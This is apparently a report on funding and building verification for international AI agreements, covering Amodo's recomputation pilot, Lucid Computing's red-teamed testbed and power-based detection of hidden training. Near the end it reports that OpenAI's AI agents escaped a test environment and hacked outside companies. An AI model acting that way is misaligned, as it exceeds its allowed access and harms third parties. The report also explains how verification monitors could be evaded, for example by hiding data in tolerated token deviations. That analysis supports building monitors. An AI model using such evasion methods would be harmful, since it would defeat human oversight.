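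Most individual grants are much smaller. On the charitable funding site Manifund (2026), a postdoctoral researcher requested about $8,000 a month for four to twelve months, or roughly $32,000 to $96,000 in total. The grant is for work on cryptographic proofs of facts about AI training, beginning with the amount of computation used. About $6,000 a month is for wages, and the rest is for expenses and overheads. Manifund approved the grant.

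### What grants can buy

The Manifund request shows why philanthropy suits early research. Its author expects the most likely failure to be that every method found either costs too much or can be broken by an attacker. In that case, the researcher would publish an analysis of the trade-off between cost and security, perhaps with proofs that certain combinations are impossible. Donors could still use that result to decide which methods to stop funding.

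Donors can also make decisions quickly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed its call on 6 October 2024 and planned to award the money by the end of December. Longview first asked for only 300 words and aimed to decide within three months of a full application. Governments are not always slower, since ARPA's Project Vela began six months after Berkner's panel recommended the research. But the United States was negotiating a test ban at the time, and the donors of 2024 had no comparable negotiation to prompt them.

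Donors do not need customers, so they can also ask grantees to give their designs away. The Survival and Flourishing Fund required open publication by default, with exceptions such as tamper-evident components that might be less secure if attackers knew how they worked.

Grants are much less useful once the work depends on chipmakers. A foundation could pay engineers to design a guarantee processor, which Petrie and Aarne think would take 10 to 40 person-years, but only AI chipmakers can put it into their products. Firmware changes also usually need the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. Longview recognised this and asked applicants to explain how their work would influence the industry. A convincing prototype may still persuade a chipmaker to cooperate.

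Frontier hardware is also expensive relative to these grants. One rack would have taken most of the money in the 2024 round, and labs train their best models on far larger clusters. Amodo and Lucid Computing, both recruiting verification engineers in 2026, have had to look for other ways to access machines.

Longview was willing to fund professional attack teams and public hacking contests, but these cannot replace a national intelligence service. Petrie and Aarne suggest that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better able to judge the strongest enclosures. Even if a device passed every test, a donor would have no authority to install it in anyone's data centre.

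### Who sets the agenda

Much of this money comes from a few sources. Open Philanthropy gave Longview $15.96 million in October 2024, several months before Longview's call, but as general support rather than specifically for verification. The Future of Life Institute helped fund the 2024 round and later initiated the Berkeley workshop. If two or three of these organisations lost interest, or made the same mistake about which technology to back, few other donors could make up for it.

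Some of the donors have financial ties to AI labs. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, took part in it. Such donors might favour verification that suits the labs they have invested in, perhaps tools that reassure a lab's customers over tools that could enforce a limit on training. The 2024 grant round does not fit that pattern well, because its call gave limits on the size of training runs as its first example of a rule to verify. But a leading lab might still welcome a limit that held back its competitors.

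The Survival and Flourishing Fund addresses concerns about influence through a fairly open selection process. It publishes how much each donor gives to each recipient. Four people, two of whom agreed to be named, evaluated the applications. Any of them could publicly object to a grant, though none did. The process favours projects that at least one evaluator strongly supports, which gives unusual ideas a better chance than averaging a committee's views would. The fund also invited work that challenged the assumptions behind flexHEGs. These safeguards mostly protect the choice between applications. The donors had already chosen the subject and could adjust the final amounts.

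Nationality may matter more than shareholdings. The fund could give money to companies and individuals only in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, so a Chinese company could not have received a grant, although a Chinese charity might have. The Berkeley participants knew of almost nobody in mainland China working on verification for AI treaties. A system meant to satisfy both the American and Chinese governments is therefore being developed with very little Chinese involvement, and Chinese officials may want to repeat much of the design and testing before they trust it.

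## Amodo's recomputation pilot in Sheffield

Amodo received about $1.2 million in the 2024 round to work on devices in or around AI chips. As of August 2026, it was still building a pilot of a recomputation system, which leaves the chips unmodified. The pilot uses a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, network taps and DiFR, a method for comparing the outputs of language models. It will test the claim that the chips are only running finished models.

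Amodo's mechanical, electronic, firmware and software engineers work in Sheffield and London for startups, universities, governments and philanthropists. The company says in a job advertisement that it wants to make it "inevitable that verification mechanisms are built", whether or not it develops the final systems itself. It also has engineers working separately on packet hashing, power analysis, tap design and memory wipes.

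Neither Amodo's description of the pilot nor Milton's article about it gives a funder or a budget. The money most likely came from philanthropy. Tallinn's 2024 grant was for general support, so Amodo could have spent some of it on the pilot. The pilot follows part of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to slow AI development together under mutual monitoring. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says its author has recommended grants for the monitoring technology and expects it to take one to two years to get ready. Milton's upper limit of £15 million for the whole field includes Amodo's work, so the pilot has presumably cost only a fraction of that.

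### From declaration to mismatch

Suppose the owner of a data centre has promised to run only approved models and to train nothing. A recomputation system would check the promise in five steps:

1. The prover declares its work. For each request, it keeps a record of the input, the output, the model and the software settings.
2. Taps on the cables compute a hash of the passing traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the data changes, and nobody can reconstruct the data from it. The prover keeps the data, and the verifier gets the signed hashes.
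3. The verifier picks segments of the traffic at random and demands the data behind them. The prover cannot send an edited version because its hash would not match.
4. The data goes to a secured verification server, which can send almost nothing back out.
5. The server reruns the declared model on the inputs and compares its results with the recorded outputs. It flags any mismatch for investigation.

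The taps must record the hashes before the verifier chooses its samples. Otherwise the prover could run whatever it liked and prepare accurate records only for the segments under inspection.

The system makes it hard to get the results of a training run out of the building, which is the goal of *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*, but the run itself could take place inside. Besides the taps, the paper's design includes a gateway device to erase signals that hashing misses, such as slight electrical or optical variations that do not change the data. An employee could still walk out with a hard drive, so the scheme also needs physical security.

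Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's upfront cost, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Traffic between the machines inside is much heavier, and Cankaya expects tapping it to require a phased build-up.

Participants in the Berkeley workshop found that the network taps may conflict with the strictest security standards for AI labs, which call for encrypted traffic. The taps can still hash encrypted data, but the server can check it only if the prover hands over the keys or a record of what it encrypted.

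The verification server is also a problem for the prover, because it reads the prover's secrets and the prover's rival has to trust it. Cankaya estimates that physical isolation could hold covert leakage to kilobits per second, for less than 1% of the data centre's cost. At one kilobit per second, stealing a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take about 250 years. But stealing a page of text, which can hold an important training trick or a sensitive customer conversation, would take about 20 seconds.

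The alternative is a server that the prover trusts. This protects the prover's secrets, but the verifier cannot read the program and would have to rely on what it can measure from outside, such as the size of the inputs. A million tokens (words or parts of words) take up about 2 megabytes, whereas the saved state of a large training run can reach 10 to 20 terabytes, millions of times more. A limit on the size of each input might therefore permit inference and block training, but researchers are still working out whether a prover could evade it by dividing training into small enough pieces.

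With either server, rerunning a program shows only that it produced the recorded output, and that program could be training a model. Plan A deals with this by restricting the data centre to a list of approved inference code and model weights.

### Why honest computers disagree

The comparison in step five is not trivial because AI chips can give different answers to the same question. They round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculation. For example, a computer that kept only three significant digits would add 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right and get 1,000, since 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 each time. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008, which rounds up to 1,010.

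A graphics processor (GPU) adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends partly on the chip model, the software version and how many other requests it is handling at that moment. Some language models send each token through only part of the network, and which part can depend on other customers' requests in the same batch.

The differences are tiny, but they can change a token, and because a language model bases each token on those before it, one changed token can lead to a different answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran the same prompt through Qwen-3-235B, a large Chinese model, 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different outputs, even though the software always chose the most likely token. A verifier that insisted on an exact match would constantly accuse honest provers, and a cheat could blame every mismatch on rounding.

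### How DiFR measures the difference

A language model scores every possible next token at each position in a text. The software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. A number called the seed determines the noise, so a verifier with the same seed can reproduce it exactly. Any remaining disagreement between an honest prover and the verifier comes from rounding.

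Karvonen and colleagues measure how far the prover's token fell short of the verifier's choice:

δ = (ℓ[v] + T·g[v]) − (ℓ[p] + T·g[p])

ℓ is the model's score, g is the noise, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the text is. The verifier's token is v and the prover's is p. If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero. Suppose the verifier's total is 7.12 for "cat" and 7.11 for "dog", and the prover wrote "dog". The gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily cause. If "dog" had a total of 4.00, the gap would be 3.12, which would suggest that the prover used a different model or different settings.

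A single token is weak evidence, so the verifier caps extreme gaps to keep one outlier from dominating, then averages the gaps over many tokens. It compares the average with a threshold it set by running the declared model on trusted hardware.

The verifier feeds in the prompt and the prover's complete answer, then calculates the scores at every position at once. Because it does not generate its own answer, an early discrepancy does not carry over to later positions. This check usually runs three to five times faster than generating the text, so a verifier with 1% of the prover's computing power could recheck perhaps 3% to 5% of the output.

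In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Where they differed, there were typically only two or three plausible alternatives. From 300 tokens of output, the method detected a model compressed to 4-bit numbers, a common way to save money, with a score above 0.999 on a standard measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A variant that compares compressed snapshots of the model's internal calculations needed only two tokens. But those snapshots show only that the model could have processed the text. A prover could write the text by other means and compute matching snapshots afterwards.

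The method worked less well when honest provers could be using different chips. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, it detected all four faults the team tried within a few thousand tokens. For a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it struggled to detect a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1 when the honest baseline combined Nvidia's A100 and H200 chips. With H200s on both sides, it did about as well as on Llama. This is encouraging for Amodo's H200 rack, but two rival governments might not agree to use the same supplier's chips for the server.

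The tests also used faults that a careless or cost-cutting company might introduce: compression, wrong settings and software bugs. A government hiding a training run would try harder. It might follow the declared settings and hide messages in the small deviations that DiFR allows. If it could choose freely among two or three alternatives for 2% of tokens without crossing the threshold, it could hide up to about 4 kilobytes in a million tokens. At that rate, smuggling out a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 trillion tokens, but a 256-bit encryption key would fit in about 8,000.

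Exact reproduction would remove the slack. The prover can use software that always adds numbers in the same order, which gives identical results as long as the hardware stays the same. The AI company Thinking Machines reports that this reduces performance by about 5%. Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) avoids that loss by predicting how a GPU will round and reproducing the rounding in a software simulation. If this works across the chips and software that labs use, a verifier could require a perfect match without slowing the prover down.

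Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to send secret data to a server. But Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that takes about 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from a 7-billion-parameter model. Proving only a random sample of tokens makes this more feasible. If a proof takes a million times as much computation as inference, proving one token in a billion adds only 0.1% to the total. However, each proof may have to cover all the text before the token, which could multiply the added computation by 10,000 for long texts.

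### How many samples are enough

Suppose that 1% of the recorded segments are false and the verifier checks 300 at random. The chance that none of the 300 is false is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment. This chance is the same whether the data centre has processed a million segments or a billion, so the server can be small.

*Fides*, an outside developer's open-source simulation of a similar tap, shows how repeated checks raise the chance of detection. In its demonstration, a device repeatedly hides one secret training step in otherwise legitimate inference. One round of checks has about a 46% chance of catching it, and ten rounds have more than a 99.7% chance. The activity records are synthetic, so the simulation tests the arithmetic and the cryptography but not the hardware.

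The 95% figure assumes complete logs, random sampling and a perfect comparison. Complete logs are probably the hardest to guarantee. If a cable bypasses the taps, its traffic is not in the records, so sampling cannot find it.

With random sampling, the prover cannot predict or influence which segments the verifier checks. The segments must be similar in size, or the verifier must check large ones more often. Otherwise the prover could put all its illegal work into a few enormous segments that make up a tiny share of the total number.

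An imperfect comparison can miss false segments or flag honest ones. If the server detects only 80% of the false segments it reruns, the chance of catching a cheat falls from 95% to 91%, which is tolerable. False alarms are more serious. If the server wrongly flags 1% of honest segments, it has a 95% chance of flagging an honest prover at least once in 300 checks. Rival governments would therefore need an agreed way to investigate a mismatch, probably starting by checking more tokens from the same source, before anyone alleged a violation.

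Small amounts of cheating are much harder to catch. If only 0.01% of segments are false, 300 samples have about a 3% chance of including one. A verifier checking 300 segments a day would have only a 59% chance of finding one after a month, and would need 100 days to reach 95%. Whether that is good enough depends on what a cheat could accomplish with 0.01% of the data centre's work.

### Proving that memory is empty

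Taps and recomputation cover what enters and leaves a rack of chips, but not what the rack is storing. Someone cheating could train a model in spare moments, keep the partial result in memory for weeks, and leak it slowly through a channel the verifier has missed.

A proof of erasure would limit how much such a cheat could accumulate. The verifier sends the rack enough random data to fill its entire memory, then asks for randomly chosen blocks of it back. Random data cannot be compressed, so a rack that returns every block correctly has no room for anything else. The rack has to return them quickly, because otherwise it could store the data elsewhere and fetch it when asked. Afterwards the operator reloads an approved model from a separate store.

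The same sampling arithmetic applies here, but each block matters more. In a rack with 100 terabytes of storage, a cheat who kept 1% of the blocks would have a terabyte, enough for a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. Checking 300 blocks would catch this 95% of the time. To catch someone who kept only 0.1%, or 100 gigabytes, as reliably, the verifier would need to check about 3,000 blocks.

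Erasure is most useful when combined with a limit on traffic. If each rack can send only 10 megabytes a second, a complete update to a trillion-parameter model takes about 28 hours to send. A verifier that wiped the rack every day would destroy the update before the transfer finished. The prover could compress the update, but would still have to start again from the approved model after every wipe.

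Wiping a rack every day is not yet practical. In an early test, Amodo apparently needed about 24 hours to wipe one and still left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Moving the solid-state drives out of the racks would remove most of the unwiped storage and might reduce the time to about 43 minutes, or 3% of each day. Operators might accept that, particularly if they could wipe racks in turn during quiet hours.

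### Amodo's status review

Amodo has published a review of the 17 pieces of engineering work that Plan A's taps and recomputation require. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises it, as does the developer of *Fides*. Between them they report grades for twelve:

| Grade | Work |
|---|---|
| Active | Recomputation algorithms; ways to check inference that does not reproduce exactly |
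| Uncertain | Memory wipes |
| Not on track | Security of the recomputation server; verification reporting; assurance of tap installation; physical security and audits; detection of side channels |
| Not started | Red-teaming of recomputation; new types of tap and bandwidth limits; reproducible inference software; reproducible network traffic |

The other five are passive optical taps, capture of the recomputation server's traffic, the path that carries models from storage to the racks, shielding against side channels, and recomputation for frontier models. *Fides* lists four pieces of work as active, six as not started, seven as not on track and one as uncertain. These add up to 18, so at least one count is wrong.

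Both companies have an interest in these gaps. Amodo could win contracts to fill them, and Lucid is building a testbed where a public research institute will attack verification tools, including attestation and power measurement. But the review is hardly promotional, since Amodo gives a poor assessment of the approach it chose for its own pilot.

The active work also has the clearest commercial use. Companies that run other developers' models do not always run them faithfully. Karvonen and colleagues report that some providers' versions of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version on one rough measure. Anthropic took weeks to find a bug that occasionally made its models answer English questions with Thai or Chinese characters. Customers and AI labs have reasons to want DiFR, and one of the paper's co-authors works at Anthropic.

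### Who could fill the gaps

A programmer could do at least part of 11 of the 17 pieces of work without special hardware. *Fides* directly addresses seven of those 11 in simplified form. The other six of the 17 are entirely physical and require buying equipment and gaining access to a data centre.

**Server security.** Nobody has yet built a server that both the verifier and the prover could accept. The verifier needs to know that the prover has not altered it, and the prover needs to know that it will not leak data. The server would need a tamper-resistant enclosure, a connection that lets data in but almost nothing out, and some way for both sides to inspect the parts. *Fides* includes a software check for secretly replaced code, but its developer does not present it as a defence against physical tampering. Makers of secure enclosures could build the enclosure, philanthropists could pay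 for a prototype, and national cybersecurity agencies could test it.

The software for reporting findings is fairly easy to build. *Fides* already has a signed log in which every entry depends on the one before, so an auditor cannot rewrite an old finding undetected. Deciding what the server may reveal about a mismatch is harder, because even a short explanation could disclose something about a secret model. Engineers could draft options cheaply, but a standards body or the governments would have to choose.

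**Tap installation.** The verifier needs evidence that every relevant cable passes through a tap and that nobody has since added a bypass. Lucid Computing regards this and the number of devices as the hardest parts of going from two servers to a hundred thousand chips. Data-centre operators and their network contractors know where the cables run, so they would have to help write the installation and inspection procedures. Amodo can practise on its own rack, though a single rack has far fewer places to hide a cable than a data centre does.

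Someone has to carry out physical audits, checking for hidden drives, radio transmitters and unlisted machines, and decide how often to repeat them. Arms-control agencies have the relevant experience. A government could start by inspecting its own data centres, as Britain inspected its own sensitive sites before the chemical weapons treaty.

**Side channels.** A computer can send information through changes in its power use, heat, radio emissions or timing. Detecting this requires specialists in analogue electronics and signals, many of whom work for universities or intelligence agencies. *Fides* can detect some repeating signals but misses weak ones. The alternative is to shield the equipment, which requires construction work.

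The new network taps must keep up with very fast links, and some would also have to enforce traffic limits. Network equipment makers and engineers who program reconfigurable chips could build them, and a grant could cover the early versions. Reproducible inference is mostly a job for AI labs and chipmakers, because the labs' production software is secret and changes often. The network may be easier to handle, because a verifier probably does not need packets to arrive in the same order each time, as long as it can check that each complete message arrived unchanged.

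**Red-teaming.** Amodo's pilot could give red teams a system to attack, but Amodo should not be the only one attacking it. Milton has asked AISI to review the pilot and, if possible, to try disguising training as inference. AISI could do this without funding an outside group, and it would test the AI side of the system. Attacks on the server, the taps and the building would need people with experience of state hacking. Lucid plans to have a red team attack a recomputation prototype within 18 months, which would be a first attempt at this.

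## Lucid Computing's testbed in a public research institute

Lucid Computing, a startup incorporated in the United States, has designed a separate project around adversarial testing from the beginning, while Amodo's pilot still needs someone to attack it. Lucid installs verification equipment in a computing cluster at a government-funded research institute in Europe, and the institute's red team tries to defeat it. Before testing begins, Lucid and the institute agree on how to publish the results, and they will publish failures as well as successes.

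The project lasts 18 months and starts with two servers, each holding eight Nvidia H100 chips. It tests claims about where the computing takes place, how the operator is using the chips, and which model the operator has loaded. Lucid Computing has not named the institute or published a budget. Amodo described the testbed as already running in the summer of 2026, so the work should finish around the start of 2028.

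### Builder and attacker

The institute writes the test plan, and Lucid does not see it in advance. Lucid then has to repair what the attackers break. A supplier that chose its own tests could pick ones it expected to pass, and Lucid has a particular reason to want good results because it sells similar technology. Without the agreement on publication, Lucid could also press the institute to delay a damaging report.

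Because the institute hosts the equipment, its red team will also have access similar to that of a government cheating on a treaty, which would own the building, employ the technicians and have months alone with the machines. The team will try forged attestations, false power readings, hidden network channels and physical tampering, among other things. Lucid has not said how many people will take part or for how long, and the results will be much weaker evidence if only a few people test the system briefly.

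Lucid Computing has set four targets:

- Estimate the H100s' computation from their power use with an error of at most 10%.
- Detect an unauthorised change in the chips' location.
- Detect network traffic above approved limits.
- Repair every vulnerability rated "high" or "critical" that the testing uncovers.

The last target is easy to meet if the attackers find little. None of the four targets specifies how often the system must catch hidden training or a substituted model, the violations that would matter most under an agreement on AI development. The published attacks may therefore be more informative than whether Lucid meets its targets.

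### How the parts work together

Suppose the institute declares that both servers will spend the next day running one approved model. It signs a job manifest, a machine-readable list of the work, and the equipment checks the declaration in four steps:

1. A control board starts before the rest of the server. It checks the components' built-in software and gives the server a fixed identity, which auditors use when they check its location. The board also signs the server's power readings.
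2. The processors attest to the software and the model they have loaded.
3. A programmable network card and a traffic limiter restrict what enters and leaves. They send inference requests to randomly chosen machines and record measurements of the traffic without keeping its contents.
4. A computer inside the cluster, which Lucid calls the assurance node, compares all this evidence with the manifest and the agreed rules. It issues a signed receipt linked to the previous one, so nobody can quietly remove an earlier result.

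If the institute started a training run overnight, the attestation from that morning would still name the approved model. But the power readings might show heavy work while few requests were arriving, and the network card might record unusual traffic between the servers. To hide the run, the institute would have to make all of this evidence consistent with the attestation.

The pieces of evidence are not fully independent, because the same control board supplies the server's identity and signs its power readings. An attacker who took over the board could falsify both. The assurance node is another obvious target because it issues every receipt.

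Unlike Amodo's taps, Lucid's first configuration does not fingerprint the contents of traffic. This protects customers' secrets, but an auditor who became suspicious a month later could find out how much data had left the cluster but not check what it contained.

### What attestation proves

When a protected area of a chip starts up, the hardware calculates a hash of the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. A remote party compares the hash with the one it expects. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system of Intel and Nvidia chips in which the graphics chip releases its encryption keys only after this check succeeds. A lab could publish the hash of a model that had passed a safety test so that customers could check that a machine had loaded the same model.

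The signature describes the software at launch. If the approved program can run any code its operator supplies later, the signature is poor evidence of what the machine did afterward. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that the signature also doesn't show where the machine is, so Lucid has to check location separately.

The manufacturer's role would be a bigger problem between rival governments. China would have to believe that Intel and Nvidia had kept their keys safe, and that the US government had not obtained them. An American inspector would have the same worry about attestation from a Chinese chip.

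Physical access is also a weakness. The signing key comes from a secret inside the machine (*TEE Anchor*, 2026), so anyone who extracted that secret could sign false reports. *PAL*M* (2026), which proposes a way to attest to properties of large models, assumes that the H100 is trustworthy and excludes physical attacks. These assumptions are reasonable for a customer renting from a reputable cloud company, but under a treaty the suspected cheat owns the machine and can tamper with it in private. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for its machines, which helps only if the verifier trusts the organisation.

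### What power readings add

A meter on the power supply provides evidence that does not come from the chip. Its readings are hard to convert into an amount of computation because the energy a chip uses per operation depends on its voltage and on the format and values of the numbers it processes, all of which the operator controls.

Suppose a chip could do 100 operations in some period and its owner declares 50. Honest work might use 1 to 1.5 units of energy per operation, so the verifier has to accept any reading up to 75 units. The owner does the declared work using the minimum 50 units, which leaves 25. If hidden operations in a more compact number format use half a unit each, the owner can do 50 of them without exceeding the limit.

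Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power record could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the chip processes some formats faster than the declared one. The 116% limit assumes every uncertainty favours the cheat at once, which may be impossible in practice, but one deceptive schedule could still hide at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% under added restrictions, including that the verifier could rerun the declared work under the same conditions.

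Lucid's estimate could therefore be within 10% on benchmarks where no one cheats and still miss cheating that far exceeds 10%. To rule that out, Lucid would probably have to combine the meter with recomputation, which it also plans to prototype.

Power readings are more promising for telling what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single H200 at Amodo and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The detection software learned only what the declared work looked like and flagged everything else. It caught at least 99.9% of five-second samples containing prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, typically within three seconds. Software that learns from examples of cheating can do worse on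 disguises it has not seen, and Kimpson cites a study in which detection of one such disguise fell to 43%.

But the method needs a reference recording that contains only declared work, and the verifier has to make it on the operator's machine. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of reference data, the software completely missed one form of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. It still raised an alarm when the verifier ran ordinary training to test it, so the test did not reveal the problem. The verifier would need other evidence, perhaps from recomputation, that the machine was doing only declared work during the recording. The experiment also used a very small model, and the simulated cheat did not adapt to the detector.

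### From 16 chips to 100,000

Lucid Computing acknowledges that 16 chips are not a frontier cluster and that scaling the system to 100,000 chips is an unsolved problem. At eight chips per server, a cluster of that size would need 12,500 control boards and probably at least as many network cards, and inspectors would have to check them all.

False alarms would also increase with the number of chips. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of honest work. A single alarm is too little data for a reliable rate, but at one every 8.8 hours, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour.

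Measuring a whole site at once might avoid this. When thousands of chips train a model together, they work in synchronised steps, which produce a rhythm in the site's power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method for detecting that rhythm in simulated data centres. With a meter taking two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate.

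Only one of the eight disguises tested defeated the meter, by varying the amount of work per step to an extreme degree. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but observing for a full day still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small training experiments, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computation to get the same result. If this holds in real data centres, a fairly simple meter could make cheating require much more computation, even where it could not rule cheating out.

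On 100,000 chips, the 10% target would allow an error equal to the output of 10,000 chips. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would take nine or ten months to perform 10²⁶ operations. A US executive order once required developers to report training runs above that size.

Lucid cannot verify computers that are undeclared or lack its equipment. It expects to measure and limit side channels but not eliminate them. Lucid describes the first configuration as "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

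### Who has invested in Lucid

Kristian Rönn and Greg Kollmer co-founded Lucid, which has about 15 staff. One of its investors, the French property-listings company ACHETER-LOUER.FR (2026), said in November 2026 that Lucid was raising about $13 million in seed funding. That is about three times the 2024 flexHEG round and roughly two thirds of Milton's upper estimate of the field's total spending by August. Some of the money may not have arrived yet. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) reports that the round closed on 4 November, but the French company's announcement that day still treated its completion as an assumption.

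The specialist investors are Juniper Ventures, Lionheart Ventures, Halcyon Futures and the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, whose founder, Geoff Ralston, used to run the startup programme Y Combinator. Lionheart has also invested in Anthropic, a potential customer. Investors who want AI to be safe may accept a lower chance of profit, so the round is weaker evidence of commercial demand than the same sum from other investors would be.

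ACHETER-LOUER.FR has no obvious safety motive. It paid $249,992 for 0.24% of Lucid, and Nexithon Technologies calculates from that price that Lucid is worth about $104 million. But the investment is hardly an expert endorsement, because the French company also buys cryptocurrency and says it would have only six months of cash if it could not draw on the rest of a bond arrangement.

The round is large for a young security company. Nexithon Technologies cites figures from the data firm Dealroom that place it in the top 4% of 6,821 seed rounds. Pramaana Labs (2026) raised more, $27 million in a seed round led by Khosla Ventures, for a different kind of AI verification. It aims to prove that AI answers in fields such as tax and medicine follow the relevant rules. Its buyers are easier to identify, since accountants and doctors already spend time checking such answers.

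Most of Lucid's new money will go to product development, existing customer projects and running costs. Some will expand its verification cluster and support pilots with public bodies, so investors are probably paying for part of the testbed while the institute provides the site and the attackers. Lucid had earlier planned to buy large numbers of AI chips, but left those purchases out of this round. If each employee costs $300,000 a year, $13 million would cover the present team for a little under three years, assuming no spending on hardware. That is enough time to finish the testbed, but Lucid will then need more revenue or another round, perhaps from investors who are less patient with published failures.

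Lucid Computing's *Lab Access Program* also offers researchers free use of a cabinet in a commercial data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they publish their findings. The program does not guarantee any AI chips, so the site is better suited to practising inspections and testing power meters than to studying a large training run.

### What customers will pay for now

Lucid has its first commercial contracts but has not named the customers. Its income comes from engineering services and renting out dedicated computing, according to ACHETER-LOUER.FR. Some customers may only want engineers or computing power, so the contracts do not yet show that anyone will pay separately for proof.

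Proof of location has the clearest market. Trusted Computing Group's *Enhancing Data Security and Residency through Trusted Confidential Computing* (2025) describes how governments and companies are enforcing rules that keep sensitive data within particular borders. An ordinary cloud invoice does not prove where the computing took place. MATS's *Lucid Computing*, a page for applicants to a research fellowship, says that Lucid is helping to develop an open standard for proving location, based on physical limits to how far away a chip can be. Export controls on chips may bring more buyers.

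In the related market for "sovereign AI", sellers promise countries and companies more control over the computing they rely on. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI among the sellers, and finds that most products from smaller companies still depend on foreign technology. Buyers might want Lucid's evidence of what these products do, but the large suppliers could provide similar evidence with their own services at no extra charge.

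Lucid can also sell proof of which model a provider is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants considered this technically feasible and commercially useful. A lab could also use it to find out whether an insider had altered its model. Lucid's version is a certificate called an AI Passport, which lasts 30 days by default, according to Lucid's product documentation. For most businesses that is much better than an annual audit, but a government hiding a training run could do a lot in that time.

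Treaty monitoring has no market yet because no treaty requires it. Even if one did, the buyers might be two or three governments, each with good reason to build the equipment itself.

### How far sales can carry the technology

Ordinary customers may well pay for much of the development anyway. Hospitals and banks want to process private data on computers they do not control, and Nvidia's *Confidential Computing for AI* says that regulation often requires them to protect this data while it is in use. Nvidia has built the necessary features into its chips, and Google Cloud rents out machines that have them. A smaller company, Super Protocol, sells software that makes confidential computing easier to use on Google's and other clouds and on customers' own hardware. By the time governments reached an agreement, many data centres might already have chips capable of attestation and engineers with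 years of experience finding faults in them.

However, Lucid's business may not grow in the direction a treaty needs. Nexithon Technologies points out that Lucid's strongest guarantees depend on one operator controlling the whole system, so it makes sense for Lucid to sell computing and verification together. Lucid could expand by adding its own racks without learning how to fit equipment into someone else's data centre. The testbed addresses that harder problem, but on only two servers.

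Most customers also do not need protection against a foreign intelligence service. A sealed enclosure strong enough to provide it would raise costs and make repairs harder, so a supplier that included it for everyone might lose business to a cheaper competitor. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that evidence from trusted chips inside a data centre is probably insufficient on its own against a state that controls the data centre.

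Some designs for rival states do not rely on such chips. In Cankaya's system, each side supplies computers that it trusts, and both rerun the work and compare results. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a design in which both sides need to trust only analogue parts that they can inspect. If governments chose a design like these, chips with attestation would contribute little to its core, even if very large numbers were sold, but Lucid's work on power meters, installation and red-teaming would still be useful.

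AI labs are a partial exception to the objection about customers, because they have reason to protect their models from foreign spies and may pay for much stronger security than a hospital would. But that security would protect a lab's machines from outsiders, while a treaty would require equipment that can catch the lab itself cheating, which the lab has less reason to pay for. A government could order a hardened version of a commercial product and pay for the extra engineering and testing.

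## AI labs: provable inference and the request for government help

Employees of the AI labs have already asked the US government to support this kind of work. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026, they asked it to back an international programme to build the "technical and governance tools" for controlling how fast automated AI development advances. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately, and they did not pledge any money, staff or equipment of their own.

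The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A week later it had more than 1,300. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

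A week before the statement, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident forced OpenAI to pause its training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the industry might have to pace development so that society could prepare. The labs face a prisoner's dilemma because each might prefer a general slowdown to a race, yet would gain by continuing while the others slowed. Verification would let a lab promise to slow down as long as its rivals did the same.

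In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta...*, Nolan (2026) reports experts as saying that the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance for confirming that a slowdown is happening and holding every company to the same rules. The word "verification" comes from these experts and does not appear in the statement.

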